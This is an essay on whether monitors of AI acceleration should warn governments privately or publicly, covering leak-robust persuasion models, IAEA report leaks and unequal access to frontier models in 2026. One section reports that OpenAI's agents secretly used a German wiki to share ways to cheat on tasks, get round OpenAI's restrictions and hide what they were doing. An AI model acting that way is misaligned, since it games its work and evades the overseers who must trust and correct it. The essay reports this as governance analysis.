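Repeated contact probably favours public messages over private ones. Ziegler's participants changed partners every round, so they could not build trust in one another or punish anyone. Yet one bad piece of private advice from a computer still affected their behaviour for up to 19 more rounds. A state institute will deal with the same few companies for years. The effect may be weaker for developers, because participants learned after each round whether the advice had been wrong and what their partner had heard, whereas a developer may wait a long time to find out whether a warning about acceleration was justified.

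Participants also knew the manager's rule, but no monitor of AI acceleration has published one. A recipient who has to guess the rule faces more uncertainty, and uncertainty hurt private messages more than public ones. Ziegler suggests a next step in which players must learn a hidden rule from experience, but nobody has run that version of the game. It would be closer to the position of a developer receiving its first warning.

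Whether the recipients can talk to each other matters most, and it could help or harm a monitor that briefs in private. Bolander's players could not agree on a plan beforehand. Two developers can, and if they do, they no longer need a public announcement to be sure of each other. The gap between briefings and announcements should therefore be smaller for companies that can talk to each other than it was for the butchers and bakers. But Ziegler's workers could not compare their advice either, and under the private rule, two workers who had done so would have recognised every false alarm at once.

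## What happens when a confidential briefing leaks?

Officials of two governments can compare what they were told privately, whereas Ziegler's workers could not compare their advice. In the earlier example, government A is easy to persuade and government B is more sceptical. Warning them privately led to 35 extra actions, all in cases where the monitor warned A and not B. If an official from B mentions that B received no warning, A can ignore its own warning, and those 35 actions are lost.

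Telling B that A got a warning does no harm. The monitor never warns B without also warning A, so B learns nothing from this. The harm a leak does therefore depends on whose message gets out.

### Three governments and one leak

In *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (2024), Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang calculated how much a sender loses from leaks, using the example of a seller with three buyers. The same numbers apply to a monitor that briefs three governments.

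Suppose there is a 50% chance that acceleration is real. Government A acts if it thinks the chance is at least 50%, B if it is at least two thirds, and C if it is at least 99.9%. A government's persuasion level is the most false warnings it will accept for every true one, which is 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.001 for C. The monitor wants as many governments as possible to act, and it values joint action more than the sum of separate actions. One acting government is worth 0.5 to it, two 1.29 and three 2.13.

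The table shows whom the monitor warns in 1,000 cases of each kind, under its best private scheme and under a noisy scheme that can survive a leak.

| Governments warned | Best private scheme, real | Best private scheme, not real | Noisy scheme, real | Noisy scheme, not real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 125 | 750 |
| A only | 0 | 500 | 125 | 125 |
| A and B | 0 | 499 | 125 | 125 |
| All three | 1,000 | 1 | 125 | fewer than 1 |
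| Any other combination | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Under the best private scheme, the monitor gets an average value of about 0.9 across the 1,000 cases where acceleration is not real. C gets no warning in 999 of those cases, but it always gets one when acceleration is real. So if A and B learn that C got no warning, they know that their own warnings are false. The monitor then gets value only from the one case in which it warned all three, and the average falls to about 0.002.

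A leak from A would not reduce the monitor's value, because A gets a warning every time. A leak from B would reduce it by a little over a quarter. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a single leak can break the best private scheme whenever some recipients are harder to persuade than others.

Only the monitor is worse off when the briefing leaks. Without the leak, A's losses from false warnings cancel out its gains from real ones. With the leak, A keeps nearly all of those gains. The monitor can no longer exaggerate, but its warnings remain fully effective when acceleration is real.

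### Hiding behind noise

Haghtalab and colleagues repair the scheme by making silence ambiguous. When acceleration is real, the monitor tosses a coin for each government and warns it only on heads. When it is not, the monitor follows the old scheme a quarter of the time and otherwise warns nobody.

The quarter comes from A's calculation after A learns from the leak that C received no warning. When acceleration is real, A is warned and C is not with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. A accepts one false warning for every true one, so it still acts if this combination occurs in at most a quarter of false cases. When acceleration is not real, the monitor keeps a quarter of its former value, about 0.22 instead of 0.002.

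In exchange, the noisy scheme warns governments less reliably when acceleration is real. In 1,000 such cases, the monitor now warns all three governments only 125 times, and in another 125 it warns nobody. Its average value in real cases drops from 2.13 to 0.94. If nothing leaks, the noisy scheme beats telling everyone the truth only when acceleration is real in fewer than about 16% of cases. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore let the sender tell the full truth when that gives a higher value.

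An honest monitor does not need the coin tosses, because if it tells every government the same true thing, no government can learn from another's message that its own was false. Adding noise would leave a random half of the governments without warning of a danger the monitor knows is real. The rule also works only if recipients know it, so the monitor would have to say in advance that it will sometimes withhold warnings on purpose. It is hard to see why anyone should accept that as a security measure, and a minister whose hospitals were unprepared because of a coin toss would not.

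A monitor can add a milder kind of noise, which is easier to defend, by holding briefings on fixed dates whether or not it has found anything. A leaked calendar then doesn't reveal whether the monitor gave a warning, though a leak of what was said in the briefing still would.

### How the damage grows

The damage from further leaks depends on what joint action is worth. Suppose each recipient may see up to k leaked messages, and the monitor wants a scheme that works whichever messages leak. If joint action is worth more than the sum of the separate actions, the loss factor can grow as 2^k until it reaches roughly the number of recipients. With 32 governments, about five leaks per recipient can leave private warnings hardly better than a public one.

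If each further action is worth no more to the monitor than the one before, the loss grows only in proportion to k. The monitor then does better by warning each government in about one real case out of k than by deciding with a fair coin toss. With ten leaks, the rarer warnings guarantee it about 3.5% of the value it would have had from false alarms, compared with about 0.05% for coin tosses, but even 3.5% gives it little reason to keep the scheme.

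These results require only that governments with a warning still act after the leaks. A stricter standard would also require that governments without a warning still do nothing. Haghtalab and colleagues show that with two or more leaks, only a public scheme can meet this standard.

Real leaks come from whoever happens to talk, and random leaks do less harm. If k randomly chosen recipients make their messages public, the monitor can keep the loss factor roughly proportional to k, even when joint action is worth more. If all k messages reach only one random recipient, the monitor can keep the loss to a constant factor, however large k is. In the three-government example, a leak from one government chosen at random leaves the monitor with an average of 57% of its value in the false cases.

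The monitor could raise that to about 91% by never warning C, since C's silence would then be uninformative. Haghtalab and colleagues call this masking. But C would also get no warning when acceleration is real. If both states are equally likely, the monitor gains 0.30 in the false cases and loses 0.84 in the real ones, so in this example masking leaves both the monitor and C worse off.

### Allies who share intelligence

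Some sharing is routine, and a monitor can plan for it. In *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022) studied a sender whose channels each reach several recipients at once. They found that the sender can still do everything it could do with private messages, unless one recipient sees every channel that another sees.

A method from cryptography lets a monitor send private messages over shared channels. Suppose one channel reaches governments A and B, one reaches B and C, and one reaches C and A. To send A a private yes or no, the monitor picks a random yes or no as a key and sends it on the channel that A shares with C. On the channel that A shares with B, it sends "same" if the message matches the key and "different" if it does not. A receives both and can work out the message. B sees only "same" or "different" and C sees only the key, so neither learns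 the message. With this method, seven channels are enough to send each of 35 governments a private message, if each government listens to a different set of three channels.

The method fails if B and C share their messages with each other, and it can fail if messages spread further than the monitor expects. Babichenko and colleagues show that private persuasion still works when four or more recipients form a ring and each shares their own message with their two neighbours. But if the neighbours pass on everything they hear, every message reaches the whole ring and becomes public.

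Intelligence alliances often have a senior partner. If that partner sees everything a smaller ally receives, the monitor can't tell the smaller ally anything in confidence. This is sometimes harmless. In the earlier example, the sceptical government B could read all of A's messages without changing anything, but if A could read B's, the monitor would lose its 35 extra actions. A monitor can rarely be sure which way information flows inside an alliance, so it would be prudent to treat close allies as one recipient and tell them all the same thing.

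### Reports that reach the press within hours

A leak becomes more likely as the number of recipients grows. If each recipient has a 5% chance of passing a document on, a document sent to three of them has an 86% chance of staying secret, while one sent to 30 has a 21% chance.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, sends its confidential reports on Iran to its member states. It circulated one on 13 November 2026, before a meeting of its Board of Governors, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) was online by 10.24 that morning, Vienna time. The Associated Press had also seen the report, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Agence France-Presse had seen an earlier one in June.

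Journalists with the same document emphasized different parts of it. Reuters led with an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let inspectors visit. The Associated Press led with Iran's statement that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under threat of attack. Readers without the full text could not tell which mattered more to the IAEA. Even Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) cited Reuters for the contents, although China belongs to the agency.

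Every member state had received the same report, so the leak exposed no contradictions in what the agency had told different governments. The complaints came from Iran, the country under inspection. On 15 November, its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, called the repeated early leaks a structural and intentional flaw in how the agency is run, according to *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In June, a deputy foreign minister had accused the agency of turning a technical report into a "tool of political pressure", according to Space War's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reports a more serious charge from Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, that the agency's director general was passing information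 to Iran's enemies.

The leaks probably did little to end Iran's cooperation. Iran suspended it under a July 2025 law, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. It cited its security and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes. But the leaks gave Iran a grievance it could raise without discussing its uranium.

After a leak, a monitor of AI acceleration is at greater risk of losing its source's cooperation than the IAEA is, because no treaty obliges a developer to give an evaluator access. Iran, by contrast, still says that it will meet its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty while it remains a party. If METR gave a confidential briefing on a company's unpublished data and a newspaper published the numbers, the company could end the arrangement that week, whoever had leaked them.

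### The incident that OpenAI kept quiet

Confidential evidence about AI also leaks. Some of what senators heard at their closed briefing in September apparently reached the press. A better-documented leak from the same month was about AI agents misbehaving, not acceleration.

Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), published on 4 September, reported that from May, OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, as a message board. In more than 15,000 edits, they shared ways to cheat on tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of this weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in.

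Outsiders also found evidence of the incident. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. The pages were public, about half the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, and server logs pointed to Microsoft computers of a kind that OpenAI sometimes uses. This public evidence made it hard for OpenAI to deny the incident.

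At first OpenAI said that it could not respond to a report it had not seen, and that the incident did not belong in its account of the Hugging Face break-in because the two were unrelated. After publication it confirmed the incident (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*). It called the episode misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed, argued that the industry has no standard for reporting such cases, and promised a reporting framework within weeks. It also denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation or pressed staff to keep quiet.

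OpenAI's one confidential recipient was the European Commission, which said on 7 September that it had received an incident report. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating. The Commission would not say when the report had arrived, which left open whether European officials had known about the incident before the Reuters story and said nothing, or OpenAI had told its regulator only after the story was published.

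The law did not settle when OpenAI should have reported the wiki incident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, noted that the EU code OpenAI had signed sets deadlines, but not for this kind of event. Later in September, the Commission said its AI Office knew of another OpenAI incident, called RubyGems, and was in touch with the company, but had received no formal report (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

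The discovery offended American politicians. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company had refused to answer. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, then asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. When a confidential briefing to one government leaks, the company should expect other governments to compare how they were treated.

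The leak also came at a bad time for congressional action. Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that the Senate was in recess until 14 September and that House leaders had just cut two weeks from the session. A staff member said that requests for hearings on Hugging Face had disappeared "into the August recess void". A monitor that makes its own announcement can choose a week when the people who need to act are available.

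Partial disclosure did not stop insiders from talking either. OpenAI itself announced the Hugging Face break-in in July, and journalists looked for what the announcement had left out. Within days, people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the company had taken more than a week to notice the break-in, according to The News International's *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?* (2026).

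### When the leaked message is true

A leak of a true message can serve as an announcement. If a newspaper names two developers that a monitor briefed separately, each learns that the other has the evidence, and the monitor has not broken its promise of confidentiality. But unlike a planned announcement, the story comes without a proposal for a joint slowdown.

A leak can also hurt a monitor that told everyone the truth, if it gave some recipients more detail than others. In the earlier scheme, developer A gets a vague report and developer B gets the exact finding. If B's version reaches A, A stops slowing down in the moderate cases, and the total falls from 70 slowdowns in 100 cases to 40. That is worse than the 50 the monitor would have got by giving both developers the vague report. A also learns that the monitor chose what to leave out, and why.

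Anthropic's public and private statements from August differ in a similar but milder way. If the private statement had leaked, the public wording would have looked accurate but evasive. METR's published review probably spared the company some of that embarrassment.

If the monitor told everyone the same thing, a leak does little damage to its credibility on AI. But people will trust it less to keep secrets, and its sources may tell it less next time. It usually can't find out who talked, so its simplest defence is to brief fewer people, which also cuts off some who kept the secret. Governments that were briefed and did nothing have more to explain than the monitor does, because voters can now ask what ministers knew and when.

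Leaked evidence of acceleration would also be harder to check than the German wiki. The data sit inside companies, so a developer could dismiss a leaked figure as forged or out of date, and nobody outside could prove otherwise. A monitor could guard against this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each briefing the same day. This short code, computed from the text, reveals nothing about the contents but lets anyone confirm later that a leaked copy is genuine. It does reveal that a briefing took place, unless the monitor publishes a fingerprint on a fixed schedule, whether or not there was a briefing.

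A leak does not undo what people did with the information while it was confidential. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that outside experts had warned was harder to monitor, the evening before the wiki story came out, so its first customers chose it without knowing about the incident. When the evidence is about AI acceleration, a head start matters more the faster research is moving. If AI is improving at twice its former rate, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a government that learns of it from a newspaper three months after its neighbour was briefed has missed what used to be six months of progress.

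## Who is left out of confidential briefings?

Most governments would be left out, because a confidential briefing goes to a few recipients and there are nearly 200 states. Nobody publishes a list of who hears evidence of AI acceleration in confidence. But there is a good record of who could examine the newest models early in 2026, and testers need early access to judge how fast AI is improving. A model is also a tool, so a country loses more by going without one than by missing a briefing, but the same companies and governments would probably choose much the same recipients for both.

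### Who could examine the newest models in 2026

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided against a general release. It gave the model to organisations that could use it to repair widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald, puts the total at more than 40 organisations and reports that Britain was the only country besides the United States with access. Anthropic said that it limited access for safety and security, and that those asking to join differed in their ability to evaluate such a model safely.

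Britain published findings from its private access to the model. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* describes a test whose results the AI Security Institute published that month. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. Ministers then wrote an open letter urging company boards to improve their defences. Governments without access to the model could read both the results and the letter.

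The European Commission met Anthropic at least three times without agreeing on terms for access to its Mythos model. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cybersecurity agency, gained "meaningful insight" from a meeting with Anthropic's staff but did not get access to the model. China got nothing, although many of its banks and government agencies run software in which Mythos had found flaws.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries. Ten days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's foreign staff, so Anthropic had to switch the models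 off for everyone. The department's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and thought the problem was minor.

Under the order, the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept the earlier preview while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reported that Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption. Two weeks later the US government restored access for more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated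 export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

However, the US government still had a say in who got access first. In late June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By July, two people familiar with the matter had told CNBC that officials now decided who joined the companies' early-access programmes, as summarised in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House said participation was voluntary.

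In September even Britain was left out. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released its newest model, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, though comparable American organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that Anthropic had not publicly explained why. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give British testers their next models until American officials had reviewed them. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, a senior official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That seems inconsistent with the institute's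 testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier.

The White House dropped its request in October. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and blames the request for Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. The AI Security Institute sent its warning to the Prime Minister seven weeks after the reversal. If the request had stood, the institute would probably have had less evidence to include.

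### Which states can test for themselves

The membership of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing to a list of states with a testing body. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Counting every EU country, they cover 35 of the UN's 193 member states. Kenya is the only African member, and there are none from Latin America or the Middle East. Some of the other 158 states, which include China and India, have AI safety researchers, but most would depend on somebody else's tests.

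Membership does not bring early access either. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, after months of talks, and still lacked access to Mythos 5.1. Sandle reported that Britain's institute sees models early only because companies agree to show them, and that Narayan would consider regulation if it helped to secure access. Most states therefore depend on Britain or the United States for an independent assessment. Britain in turn depends on American companies, which may need to consider Washington's wishes.

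On 30 November Burnham offered to open "the capabilities and expertise" of the institute to other countries. The Prime Minister's Office named no countries and set out no terms. The institute can teach others how to test a model, and could probably help them interpret published figures. It is less likely to be able to share what a developer showed it in confidence, because companies would show it less if they expected it to pass the information on. Other countries seem to want the institute's help. In April the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, told reporters that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from its work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

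### What exclusion costs

The first disadvantage of being left out is having less time to prepare. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, some perhaps without safeguards against misuse. A partner that began scanning its software in early April had eight months to prepare before the earliest date in that forecast, the start of December 2026, while ENISA had less than three.

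Excluded countries benefit when an American partner fixes a flaw in software that banks use everywhere, because their own banks can install the fix. But the partners' work doesn't cover systems that only an Indian payments company or a German savings bank uses. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that Indian firms asked Anthropic for early access to the model so that they could test their own systems. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, argued that all relevant institutions should have the model "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026).

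A developer that slows down protects everyone, but if none does, each country has to make its own preparations. A government that cannot influence the research can only prepare, so a late warning deprives it of the most useful thing a warning could give, which is time.

Exclusion also weakens a country in negotiations. Suppose a leading AI power wants a state with important chip factories to join a slowdown, which would cost that state 10. The state's help is worth 15 to the AI power if acceleration is mild and 30 if it is severe, and the two normally split the gain equally. If only the AI power has seen the evidence, and the chip state thinks mild and severe acceleration are equally likely, the chip state estimates that its help is worth 22.5 to the AI power and asks for 16.25.

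| Acceleration | Value of the chip state's help | Price if both have the evidence | Price if only the AI power has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 15 | 12.5 | No deal |
| Severe | 30 | 20 | 16.25 |

In the severe case the chip state gets 3.75 less than it would have with the evidence. In the mild case secrecy hurts the AI power too. It refuses to pay 16.25 for something worth 15, and both sides lose a deal that would have gained each of them 2.5. The AI power could say that acceleration is only mild, but it would have a reason to say so in the severe case too, so the chip state has no reason to believe it.

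The disputes of 2026 show how quickly that kind of distrust grows. At the G7 summit in June, Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access, and Emmanuel Macron warned that France would not buy models that Washington could switch off overnight. Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch". In September, British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. The White House said it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), but British officials would have found it hard to tell that motive from protectionism. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested that Britain might see American software sooner if it restricted online speech less. If access becomes a reward for concessions on other subjects, governments will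 have reason to treat a warning about AI as a bargaining move too.

### How outsiders can infer a warning

A government that receives a confidential warning usually has to act on it, and other governments can watch what it does. *Anthropic's Mythos AI model triggers crisis meetings among top global officials* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reported that in April the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve discussed Mythos with the heads of the largest American banks. British regulators held urgent talks with banks that month. Anyone who read the news could conclude that people with better information were worried.

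How much an outsider should trust a sign such as an emergency meeting depends on how often it appears when there is no serious acceleration. Suppose serious acceleration occurs in 20 of 100 cases, and informed governments hold emergency meetings in 16 of those 20 and in 8 of the other 80. An outsider who sees a meeting should put the chance of serious acceleration at 16/24, or two thirds, and one who sees no meeting should put it at 4/76, or about 5%.

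Both conclusions can cause trouble. An outsider who correctly infers the danger still doesn't know its size, its timing or what to prepare for, and might prepare for the wrong thing. The 5% estimate is falsely reassuring in the four cases where the informed governments knew of the danger and did not act. If those governments also restrict exports or call meetings for commercial reasons, so that the sign appears in 32 of the 80 harmless cases, seeing it raises the estimated chance of danger only to one third. The June order was such a sign, and a European minister could have read it as evidence of a dangerous model, as a trade measure or as part of Washington's quarrel with Anthropic.

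An informed government can prevent these inferences only by avoiding visible action, which makes the warning much less useful. It could still prepare in secret, such as by moving sensitive data, but it couldn't pass emergency laws or brief its hospitals.

### The case for a small circle

There is a good argument for briefing only a few parties, because the US and Chinese governments and a handful of companies could carry out most of a slowdown if the evidence justified one. The joint pause that Anthropic described in June depends on the few laboratories near the frontier. Gordon Goldstein wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that it would also need cooperation from China and the chip industry, including Taiwan's TSMC. Clemens Fuest of Germany's ifo Institute said in June that the United States controls 75% of the world's AI infrastructure, China 15% and Europe less than 5%.

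Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely, and larger groups take longer to agree. The European Union began its first sustained tests of a Mythos model five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, although the American order caused part of the delay.

Anthropic chose the 2026 circle from organisations that could repair software, and Washington then selected by nationality. Neither chose members for their ability to slow AI research. The circle included JPMorganChase but not China, whose agreement a slowdown would need. Taiwan, another necessary partner, belongs to neither the UN nor the network of testing institutes. A monitor that copied the existing lists for a briefing on AI acceleration would leave out some of the governments that matter most and include many firms that cannot affect the pace of research.

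If the monitor chose the right circle to brief, it would then have to consider two kinds of state. A state that can slow development needs to know how large the speed-up is, how the monitor measured it and who else knows. It may also need details of particular laboratories to verify a slowdown. A state that can only protect its people needs to know the size of the speed-up, how confident the monitor is in it and roughly what might happen and when. It doesn't need the details that developers most want to protect, such as the methods that make their research faster.

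Most of the case for briefing only a small group therefore concerns those details. Competitors cannot copy a method from a leaked conclusion, so the risk of leaks is a poor reason to withhold the conclusion from Kenya or Brazil. Sending a conclusion also does not take months. ENISA was waiting for a working model, which raised questions of security and terms that a two-page summary does not. And a government can prepare its hospitals without coordinating with anyone first.

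One objection survives this test, which is that even the bare conclusion could set off a race between rivals. A monitor can't tell 150 governments without the rivals hearing, so this risk is a reason to give the few who can slow development time to agree before the rest learn. It justifies a delay but not permanent exclusion, and the delay should be short because the excluded states lose preparation time every day it lasts.

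The governments and companies able to slow AI development also gain the most from being ahead. The United States and its developers would get much of the profit and power from faster research, while countries with no frontier developer would share the risks and get much less of the benefit. If confidential briefings reach only those with the strongest reasons to continue, nobody outside can press them to act on the warning. Leaks and visible preparations may accidentally create some of that pressure.

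### What the network, the G20 and the UN offer the rest

The network of testing institutes exchanges methods, which helps countries that already have testers and systems to test. In December 2025 its members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They met again in Seoul in 2026 to discuss how to measure what AI systems can do. But no published rule requires members to share findings, and the strongest member sees the network partly as a place to pursue national goals. In a February statement from NIST (2026), the agency that houses the American testing centre, the centre promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

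The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. But Burnham hopes to agree his Manchester Compact at the leaders' summit in November 2027, and he acknowledged that the world could not wait until then, The Straits Times reported. As of early December, the compact is only a set of principles, though the one on developers' openness would help excluded states more than any private channel. Donald Trump, however, has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, and a G20 agreement on openness would mean little without the country where most developers work. Even a successful compact would bind only G20 members, leaving out most of the world's states.

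Every state has a seat at the UN, but the UN has the least information to share. A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 set up a panel of 40 scientists and a yearly dialogue on AI governance among member states. The panel's task is to summarise existing research, so it can pass on only what monitors publish. In September Darren Jones, a former British minister, asked Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. No such treaty exists. The World Health Organization can alert all its member states to an outbreak through a confidential website, but a monitor that wanted to warn every government privately about AI acceleration would have no comparable channel.

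## Can a secret warning be legitimate?

Governments that have to wait for a warning, and voters in the countries whose ministers heard first, can still accept the delay if they know the reason for it and who decided on it. Monitors can offer four reasons for secrecy: companies share data only in confidence, details could help attackers or rivals, news of rapid progress could speed up an AI race, and markets or the public might overreact. The fact that a warning may persuade better in private does not justify secrecy, because the extra persuasion comes mostly from false alarms.

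### Companies share data only in confidence

The best evidence for this reason comes from international organisations. *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, describes a "disclosure dilemma". A government or company has proof that someone is breaking a rule. Releasing the proof would help enforce the rule but also let others adapt in ways that hurt whoever released it. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany published drone photographs of mass graves. Serbian leaders learned what the drones could see, and went back to destroy the graves. Publishing photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba won President Kennedy support in 1962, but a CIA assessment the next year found that it had damaged American spying. Cutting out the sensitive parts often doesn't help, because outsiders have little reason to believe what is left.

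Carnegie and Carson's answer is an international body that can keep secrets, check the evidence and publish its conclusions without the details. The United States helped set up and fund the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, but at first withheld intelligence linking top leaders to atrocities. After the tribunal held more closed hearings and used intelligence to find other evidence, American officials shared more intelligence, which helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević.

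The statistical evidence is about nuclear weapons. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) compiled data on intelligence disclosures and analysed all known cases of nuclear proliferation. As the IAEA got better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The rise in sharing is better support for the theory than the fall in facilities, which probably had several causes, because the agency's inspectors also gained wider legal powers in the 1990s.

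This evidence applies only partly to AI, because the dilemma exists only for those who want to disclose what they know. In 1998 Canada held back many documents that could have helped to clear it of the charge of unfairly subsidising its aircraft industry. A developer with reassuring data is in the same position, and a confidential channel would help it to disclose them, but a developer with alarming data may not want to disclose them at all. A voluntary confidential channel will therefore tend to collect more reassuring evidence than alarming evidence, unless companies have another reason to be frank, such as wanting the state's help against spies.

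The tribunal also published its indictments. Its record supports keeping data secret while publishing the finding, which is roughly what METR did with Anthropic, but it doesn't support a warning that the public never hears. Carnegie and Carson point out that a state can steer an international body towards its enemies by starting and stopping its supply of intelligence. A developer that chooses which experiments a monitor sees has similar power.

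### Rivals, races and panic

The risk of helping rivals is a good reason to keep methods secret. An account of how a laboratory organises thousands of AI agents would be close to a set of instructions for doing the same. The size of the speed-up is much less useful to a competitor, although a large figure shows that the investment is worthwhile. Anthropic's figures and METR's estimate are already public, so rivals would learn little from another number of the same kind.

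A monitor may also need to hide how it discovered an undisclosed speed-up. Suppose it inferred one from a developer's purchases of computing power. If it explained this, the developer could disguise its next purchases, as the Serbian leaders did with the graves.

Fear of a race can justify delaying publication briefly while the leading powers talk, but secrecy can also feed a race. In the 1960 presidential campaign, Kennedy accused the Republicans of letting the Soviet Union pull ahead in long-range missiles. President Eisenhower had intelligence that showed no sign of a large Soviet lead but would not publish it. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead, but Kennedy's government still greatly expanded the missile force. A rival that hears nothing about AI acceleration may likewise assume the worst, so a monitor has an especially weak case for withholding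 reassuring evidence.

Panic is a danger in banking. Carnegie and Carson give the example of a bank whose published loans set off a run. Depositors have more reason to withdraw when they expect others to, so once the loans are common knowledge, even those who would have waited take their money out. The International Monetary Fund classifies sensitive banking documents in three tiers.

News of AI acceleration could affect share prices in a similar way. It is much less likely to affect hospitals or power grids that way, because one operator's preparations don't hurt another. The public warnings of June and November 2026 led to headlines, accusations that the warnings were marketing, and a new Cabinet committee in Britain, which looks more like under-reaction. Closed briefings also create a separate market problem, because the people in the room can trade on what they hear. The US Justice Department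 investigated share sales that several senators made in early 2020, after closed briefings on the new coronavirus and before the market fell. It brought no charges, but suspicion alone damages trust in the next briefing.

### Could the policy survive being known?

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. He reasoned that if a plan can succeed only in secret because everyone would resist it, they would resist it because it is unjust. John Rawls similarly required in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people choose the basic principles of their society on the understanding that everyone will know what they are. Rawls was writing about a society's main institutions, not single policies, so applying his idea to briefings stretches it a little.

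The test applies to the policy, not to each message. Police can announce that they use unmarked cars without telling drivers which ones. A monitor could likewise announce that it briefs the governments that can slow development and publishes each finding 30 days later. Other governments might object, but the policy would still work. A policy of never telling the public, because voters would demand a halt, fails the test, since it works only as long as voters don't know about it.

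Passing the publicity test is not enough, however. A monitor that planned a fixed share of false alarms could publish that rule and governments could still obey its warnings, although doing so would leave them no better off. Kant himself recognized that passing the test doesn't prove a policy is just, because a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide an unjust one.

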